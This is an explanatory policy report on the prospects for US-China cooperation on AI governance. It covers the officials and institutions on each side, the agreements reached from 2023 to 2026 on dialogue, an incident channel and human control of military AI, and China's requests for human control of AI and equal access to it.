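# US-China cooperation on AI governance: its prospects, and what reports from Chinese government-affiliated bodies show about them

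## Who speaks for each government on AI?

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are in the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments began an official dialogue on AI risks, four months after Beijing announced such talks as an outcome of a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. How far the talks can go depends partly on what the Chinese government wants from them. Outsiders judge that largely from documents, many of them from research institutes that the Chinese state owns, supervises or funds.

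In November 2023, for example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, published a paper on the governance of large AI models. Its list of risks includes sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control over AI systems, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. A Fudan University commentary (2026), published ten days after the May summit, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

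Suppose a Chinese institute publishes a report that warns about losing control of AI and calls for cooperation. A reader in Washington could conclude that Beijing shares this fear and wants to work on the problem together. The same reader could also conclude that only a few researchers are worried and nobody above them has taken up the issue, or that the institute wrote what foreigners like to hear. The text alone won't settle this, so the reader first needs to know what sort of document it is, which body issued it, and which officials would take part in any talks.

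### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the two governments may not have the same models in mind. Before the dialogue began, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that he expected negotiators to try to agree on basic terms such as this one, as reported in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A US executive order of June 2026 requires security agencies to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" using a benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The benchmark is classified, so Chinese officials could not apply the same definition.

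Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves. The two concerns are often raised together because AI systems that improve this way could advance too fast for people to supervise them.

The Trump administration prefers to call artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability, so an American text about an "SI incident" may concern an ordinary system.

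Diplomats distinguish Track 1, talks between governments, from Track 2, talks between experts without official authority. The first Track 1 meeting on AI between the two countries took place in Geneva in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series of meetings mainly of Chinese and Western scientists, began in 2023 and has produced joint statements on severe AI risks. The Brookings Institution in Washington has a separate Track 2 dialogue with a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants in Track 2 talks can speak more freely than officials but cannot commit their governments to anything.

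### What "cooperation" can mean

The word covers at least four activities, which ask very different amounts of a government.

Talking is the least demanding form of cooperation, because either side can do it without changing anything at home. In a fact sheet on the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House described the new US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue as a means "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

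The same fact sheet also records an agreement to set up an incident channel, through which one government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. Giving such a warning is harder than it sounds, because somebody has to recognise the incident while it is unfolding, get permission to admit to it, and reach a person in the other government who understands the message.

Sharing safety methods goes further, because a government that explains how it tests models also reveals what its tests can and cannot catch. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

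Accepting limits means promising not to do something. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments do not always move from talk to limits in order, since this statement came almost two years before the agreement on an incident channel. A narrow limit that neither side minds may be easier to reach than a frank conversation about test results.

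### The Chinese side

China has many bodies with a stake in AI but, as Asia Society argues, none has both the expertise to judge frontier models and authority over all the fields those models affect.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data security and algorithms; clears generative AI services through a filing system |
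| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research; has sent a vice minister to international AI safety meetings |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks and promotes its proposals for global governance |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and trade measures |
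| Ministry of Public Security | Polices cybercrime and network security; protects critical information systems |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and threats to the state |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, including investment in data centres |
| People's Liberation Army | Follows commercial advances in AI for military use |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity; writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance |
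| CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry; has carried out third-party AI evaluations since 2018 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of institutes, presented in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |

Communist Party bodies rank above the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sits under a Party commission for cyberspace affairs, whose members include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest leadership body. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. He therefore runs the main regulator of Chinese chatbots while sharing responsibility for what Chinese citizens may read, which is relevant to what CAC documents mean by "safety".

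CnAISDA is a network, though its name makes it easy to mistake for an agency. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Several members test models but the network itself does not, so an American official looking for the Chinese equivalent of a government testing centre would have to choose among its members.

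Vice Premier He Lifeng speaks for China in the dialogue with Washington. He led the delegation that met Bessent in New York on 20 September 2026 for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carries the report from the state news agency Xinhua, which mentions AI in one sentence at the end. A few days later, a commerce ministry spokesman named He and Bessent as the leads for the two sides and described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

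The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania had led for China in Geneva two years earlier. Beijing has thus moved the subject from diplomats to He Lifeng, a Politburo member who handles finance and trade. He Lifeng far outranks the diplomats and can raise AI alongside tariffs, but he does not run the bodies that regulate or build the technology. Cai Qi oversees the cyberspace system, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology. Any promise He Lifeng makes about Chinese models would need their cooperation.

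### The American side

Responsibility in Washington is about as scattered, with the difference that several of the offices are new or have recently changed hands.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury Department | Leads the dialogue with China under Bessent, who also leads the trade negotiations |
| State Department | Conducts diplomacy; its arms control bureau covers strategic stability and the risk of escalation |
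| Commerce Department | Controls exports of advanced chips; sets technical standards |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within Commerce | Tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers; cannot block a release |
| National Security Agency | Does offensive and defensive cyber work; has considerable AI expertise of its own |
| Department of Energy | Has tested models for nuclear and radiological risks in a classified setting since April 2024 |
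| National Security Council (White House) | Coordinates security policy; shared the lead of the US delegation in Geneva |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Coordinates cyber policy; helped to draft the June 2026 executive order |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | Promotes AI development; had a hand in the 2025 AI Action Plan |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | Coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public |

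Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's head of research among the members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The administration is therefore negotiating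 with Beijing while still working out its own policy.

Formal responsibility is also a poor guide to who decides. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The official who leads the talks on AI risk therefore also has much influence over how much computing power China can get, and his Chinese counterparts will almost certainly notice this.

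American statements are also hard for Chinese analysts to interpret. On 29 September, days after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", in a speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Yet a Fox News report of the same day, relayed by Mint, quoted him as saying that both he and Xi want regulations. These positions are not strictly incompatible, since a president can want national rules and reject international ones, but a reader in Beijing who relied on only one of them would badly misread American policy.

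### The kinds of Chinese text

Chinese writing on AI comes in at least seven forms, which do not deserve equal weight as evidence of what the government intends.

- A leader's speech states the line of the top leadership in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".
- A ministry statement gives a ministry's position or its version of an event, often through a spokesperson, as with the commerce ministry's remarks on the New York talks. Official accounts of meetings with foreigners have a name of their own, readouts, and each tells one side's story. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xinhua had Xi calling on both countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent described an agreement that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's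 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the two versions together.
- A binding rule creates duties that companies must meet. The CAC, for instance, requires security assessments from developers of the large language models on which other services build.
- A standard is a technical specification of how to build or test something. TC260 has written one for testing the output of generative AI, which covers bias, privacy violations and politically unacceptable content. Standards differ in rank too: TC260 first issued this text as a technical document, and by 2024 it was adapting it into a more authoritative national standard.
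- A non-binding framework sorts risks into categories and recommends measures that nobody is obliged to take. The leading example is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, with a second version a year later.
- An institute report is research that a government-affiliated institute publishes under its own name. CAICT's 2023 paper on large models belongs here. The industry ministry supervises the institute, but the paper is not a decision of the ministry.
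- A signed essay or article carries the view of the people who sign it. Xue Lan, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, was a co-author of a 2024 article in the journal *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Xue also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, which makes him worth reading, but the article committed only its authors.

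## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the United States and China endorsed an international declaration on AI risk, supported two United Nations resolutions, affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and twice agreed to hold talks between their governments. None of these agreements is legally binding. Most are documented in a text or, failing that, in two matching accounts. The evidence for what would be the most far-reaching commitment, on AI in military operations, is a statement by the US Treasury secretary in a television interview.

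### Declarations and one meeting, 2023 to 2024

The two countries first endorsed the same text on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, on 1 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or catastrophic harm, by accident or through misuse, and promised to work together to identify such risks. Britain led the negotiations as host. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended for the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended for China. The signatories left each country free to regulate as it liked and set up no way to check on one another. The next day, a smaller group that included the United States but not China backed a plan for governments to test new models before release.

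Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The only meeting that followed took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. According to the state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026), the delegations discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. They issued no joint text. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Washington had ruled out bargaining over its export controls beforehand, so the delegations could not negotiate over the main Chinese complaint.

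After the Geneva talks, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. There is little public evidence of why. The change of administration in January 2025 and that year's trade war would explain much of the gap, but not the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure. Although they had abandoned the channel, the two governments still agreed on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons during those months. The newsletter article treats that statement as a product of the Geneva talks. If this is right, a single inconclusive meeting led to the most specific commitment the two countries have made in writing, and a dull first session of the new dialogue would be a poor guide to what it can achieve.

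In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted the US resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, in March with more than 120 co-sponsors. It adopted the Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, in July, and both passed without a vote. Both resolutions exclude military AI, and because they are recommendations, they did not require either government to change its domestic policies.

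In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi addressed part of what the resolutions had left out. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and added that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the two points at the time. CCTV News repeated them in October 2026, which suggests that Beijing still stands by the statement under a different American president.

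The Lima statement required little new of Washington, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for such decisions. China had made no comparable public promise, so outsiders learned more about Chinese policy than American policy from the statement. The statement is also narrow. Neither country would break its word if an officer recommended a launch because an AI system reported incoming missiles, or if a president approved targets that another system had picked. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy wrote in May 2026 that a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. He proposed that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed operating rules, and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia. No public agreement of this kind has followed.

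### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May. The ministry published no agenda.

Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the summit, alongside those on trade and investment. He said they would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, though they took eighteen to begin. The Chinese side confirmed neither the timetable nor the aim. This may be because Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, which would make a promise to keep powerful models from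 non-state actors more awkward for Beijing than for Washington. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had offered a broader and vaguer theme, saying that the two sides should check their brakes before setting off.

The general formula for the relationship also differs slightly between the two capitals. In the White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two countries are to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". When Guo used the formula in September to explain why China wanted AI talks, he put "respect" before "fairness" and "reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Chinese officials often use "respect" when they object to pressure from abroad. The difference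 could matter in talks where one government asks another how it controls its most advanced technology, though it would hardly matter in a trade deal.

### Washington, September 2026

The New York talks between He Lifeng and Bessent on 20 September also prepared for Xi's visit. Bessent afterwards called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that count as national security threats.

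Chinese officials put much less emphasis on AI in their account of the meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) includes the commerce ministry's summary, which lists tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. The summary has one sentence on AI and does not mention the American proposal.

The presidents sent mixed signals on 24 September, the main day of the summit. Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post and a Bloomberg report that he expected no move towards guardrails. At the White House the same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi may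 not have wanted binding rules either, but he did not describe China's position as Trump had.

The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Besides the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel, the fact sheet includes a plan to hold the next exchange by November 2026. Stan pointed out that it does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what sort of notification each side would give the other. The agreement leaves open when a government should send a warning and what the warning should contain.

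The Chinese account of these results is close to the American one. CCTV News reported an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a channel for AI incidents. It called the summit an important breakthrough. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These communications are separate from the AI channel, though an incident involving an AI-controlled weapon could presumably require both.

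Officials on each side then described limits to the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo answered that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel. Both positions imply a modest bilateral dialogue for now, but they would conflict if the two governments tried to turn its results into rules for other countries, because Kratsios opposes a global regime and Guo wants one that includes those countries.

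### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

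This was a statement of American intent, and no Chinese official had publicly promised to exchange testing methods. The American description of the talks had also changed considerably in six months. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. By September his priority was an alert system, and in November he added testing and human control. A government still learning about a subject may well add to its agenda like this. The changes also meant that his Chinese counterparts could not have worked out from the May announcement what they would later discuss.

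Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The table compares the accounts of this meeting with those of the two earlier summits.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Bessent: talks on "AI protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, possibly within four to eight weeks | Foreign ministry: a constructive exchange on AI and an agreement to start a dialogue, without details of its scope |
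| Washington, September | Fact sheet: a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents"; agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | State television: an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next session in November; a channel for AI incidents; the term stays "artificial intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: humans always involved in military decisions and no autonomous major military actions; Trump: "joint guardrails" | Readout: greater cooperation on AI; Xi: coordination against safety risks, and AI always under human control |

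The American and Chinese accounts from September match on almost everything except what to call the technology. The White House reported that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", and Trump later claimed that Xi likes it, but CCTV News wrote of artificial intelligence throughout and treated the new term as a curiosity of American politics. Since the rest matches so well, officials had almost certainly settled the wording together before Xi went home. The May and November accounts have much less in common, so it is safer to assume that the governments agreed on a general idea then and each described it in its own way.

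### What did the leaders agree about military AI?

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

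These are three different commitments. The first, taken literally, covers every military decision a machine makes, even a drone's choice of flight path. The second covers only major actions, which Bessent did not define. The third covers only the launch of an operation and would let machines choose targets by themselves once it is under way. Negotiators would have had to choose among these versions to write a joint statement, but they seem not to have done so. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

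Xinhua's report contains nothing equivalent to any of the three. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the report, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words in a statement that day. This could be read as broader than what Bessent described, since it would include military AI. But Xinhua presents it as a call by Xi, not as an agreement between the two presidents, and the passage does not mention weapons or armies.

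The gap has several possible explanations. Beijing may consider the military point covered by its general sentence about human control. It may have accepted the point in conversation but prefer not to announce a limit on its own forces. Or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. The Lima statement counts somewhat against the first two explanations, because in 2024 Chinese state media did publish a specific commitment on nuclear weapons and a general one on military AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that on the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. This also counts against the first two explanations, since the leaders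 were evidently able to put a military principle in writing that day. The cautious conclusion is that Trump and Xi discussed military AI and Xi did not object to what Trump said, but their officials agreed on no text.

A firm commitment would matter because both militaries want to use AI to act faster. In early 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to CCTV News. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make.

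An incident that CNN reported in September, and that CCTV News retold for Chinese viewers, shows why the exact wording matters. An American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship on the high seas, and a report based on its output described the ship as carrying nuclear material. US forces had begun preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report and found out how the analyst had produced it, which prevented the boarding. Humans were involved at every stage, so the incident would have been consistent with all three of Bessent's formulas, none of which requires anyone to check the AI's work.

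### Trump's "guardrails"

Trump made separate claims about Shenzhen, telling NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing, at least on a minimum basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which credits Reuters. He told Fox News that the two would work together on reasonable AI rules, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*. At the White House on 20 November, he went further and announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

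KJZZ noted that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries. Some press reports have described his remarks as an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Trump's answer to NBC rules that out because neither government has defined a minimum. In China, Global Times wrote that Trump had said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but did not report that Xi had agreed to any.

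The remarks are still some evidence of Washington's position. Eight weeks earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI as it was. KJZZ links the change to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House cyber director. If these domestic problems changed his mind, his interest in rules may not outlast them. But officials who want to negotiate something specific with Beijing can now cite the president.

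### What is in place in early December 2026

The United States had not published a readout of the Shenzhen meeting by 20 November, according to a Bloomberg report printed in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and it does not appear to have published one since. China's readout is therefore the only official written account of what the presidents said to each other about AI in Shenzhen, and the American version comes from interviews and a press conference.

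Whether the dialogue has formally met depends on which meetings count. The Chinese commerce ministry regards the New York talks of 20 September as a first dialogue on AI. A few days after those talks, the White House implied the same by referring to the "next" exchange, which was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that conversation, but there is no public record of a separate session with its own delegations and agenda. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. One of the two governments would probably have announced a full session on AI too.

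The evidence that the incident channel works is even weaker. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society worldwide, told CCTV News in early October that, as he understood it, the channel had started to operate, and that the two sides had reached an understanding in principle about it as early as May. Rudd is well connected but speaks for neither government, and on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Saying that a body has started to operate can also mean very little, since the White House announced in September that the Board of Trade had begun to operate about seven weeks before its first meeting. Neither government has publicly named the offices at each end of the AI channel or reported using it.

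China still treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too, since the same two men lead both. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military commitment in writing, set a date for the dialogue or confirm that the channel is open.

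## What does China ask for in global AI governance, and through which bodies?

Chinese leaders want AI to stay under human control and every country, including China, to have access to it on equal terms. They have repeated both requests since October 2023, with much more detail on access than on control. The US government is willing to discuss human control but has so far refused to discuss equal access, which would mean giving up its export controls on advanced chips.

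Most of the evidence comes from five texts. The first is *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi announced at a forum on China's Belt and Road investment programme and which appears on the foreign ministry's website. China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the secretary-general in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. That July, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which published a thirteen-point plan, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the same day. Xi opened the next conference on 17 July 2026.

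These texts are more authoritative than any institute report, but they commit China to rather little. Apart from Xi's offers of aid to developing countries, they contain no promise with a number or date that outsiders could check.

### What China asks for on safety

Chinese leaders were asking for human control of AI well before the current dialogue. In the 2023 Initiative, China asked AI developers to ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". It also proposed a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and asked that people be able to review, monitor and trace AI. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, repeated the call for human control and added calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These are mostly tasks for governments, so the main change in three years is a shift in responsibility for control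 from developers towards governments.

Several of China's older requests resemble what American officials have recently proposed. In a policy text published in 2023, China called on countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. Bessent's aim in May 2026 of keeping powerful models from non-state actors was close to that policy. In the same text, China asked major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, and Biden and Xi used nearly the same words in Lima a year later.

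The Action Plan of 2025 has similar overlaps. Its tenth point, on safety, includes sharing information about AI risks and threats and developing emergency responses to them. The two governments agreed on an incident channel fourteen months later. Another point suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. China offered this as help for developing countries, so it may not have had American laboratories in mind. Still, Chinese officials could agree to Bessent's request to exchange testing methods without departing from their published position.

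At Davos, Ding addressed safety mainly by comparing AI development to driving on a motorway, where nobody dares to accelerate without knowing that the brakes work. According to the official account in the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role and countries to write "strong and effective rules" together, but he did not describe any of those rules. His language on rules is still the firmest in the five texts, and he oversees science and technology policy in China.

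Li's examples of risk in Shanghai were more ordinary, and included machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily. CTILS's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* reports that he said countries urgently needed more consensus on how to balance development and security. He treated safety as something to weigh against growth, which was the subject of much of his speech.

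Xi went further in his 2026 address, saying that governance must be precise and effective and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, considers this the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically about AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, she notes that he used the phrase in January, but about future technologies in general.

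What Xi meant by "loss of control" is less certain. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks that here the phrase probably refers to AI systems going wrong. She also sees a hint of concern about model design in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which are roughly flaws in the technology and harms that follow from its use. But she doubts that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worries about AI whose goals diverge from human ones. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, discussed the broader concern of preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI.

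Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a modest but real change in the same speech. She says Chinese leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks and treated the dangers of China's underlying models as distant while those models lagged behind American ones. In her view, the dangers are closer now that the models are approaching the frontier, and China also has more reason to reassure foreign customers. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

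A single phrase in a speech isn't enough evidence to choose between these readings. But it matters inside China, because officials and researchers who want to work on loss of control can now quote Xi. It also makes it harder for a Chinese negotiator to dismiss the subject as an American obsession. Outsiders can infer little from it about which measures Beijing would accept. The technical detail is in TC260's safety frameworks.

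The texts also contain no request to slow AI development. The closest is Ding's statement that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". Xi compared AI to a horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The United States would therefore be asking for something Beijing has never publicly requested if it proposed pacing the development of frontier AI, but not if it proposed exchanging test methods.

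### Access, sovereignty and the Global South

China's requests on access are more pointed. In the Initiative, it demanded equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposed disrupting supply chains through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China did not name the United States, but the passage fits American chip controls and the groups Washington forms with its allies. The Action Plan makes a milder call to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

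In the part of his speech on safety, directly after asking for human control, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". In Xi's framing, a country that protects its own security at the expense of others contributes to the security problem. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) places the remark in the context of American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology.

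American officials treat export controls as separate from AI safety, as they did in Geneva, but Chinese officials can raise chips in any discussion of AI safety and remain fully consistent with Xi's speech. The two sides may therefore disagree in their bilateral dialogue about whether chips belong in a safety meeting.

China also calls for open-source AI in the Initiative and the Action Plan, and Xi did so again in 2026. Open-source AI appeals to poorer countries because their companies and universities can run a free model without asking anyone for permission, and China gains from it too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She also notes a tension with safety, because more powerful models are riskier to release. The Action Plan already mentions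 safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, though perhaps to stop know-how from leaking abroad rather than for safety.

When Chinese officials speak of sovereignty, they mainly mean that foreign AI providers should obey local law and must not use the technology to manipulate public opinion or interfere in politics, and that countries should be free to choose their own path. In 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that every country has the right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*. Around the time of the 2026 conference, the Cyberspace Administration of China released an initiative on AI agents with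 a section on respecting "diverse governance models".

Many governments without a large AI company will like this principle. It also protects China's own system, because a state that insists on its own path can refuse international standards on censorship or surveillance. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would apply the principle when it is inconvenient. She cites Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and is unlikely to accept the project as a form of cultural diversity.

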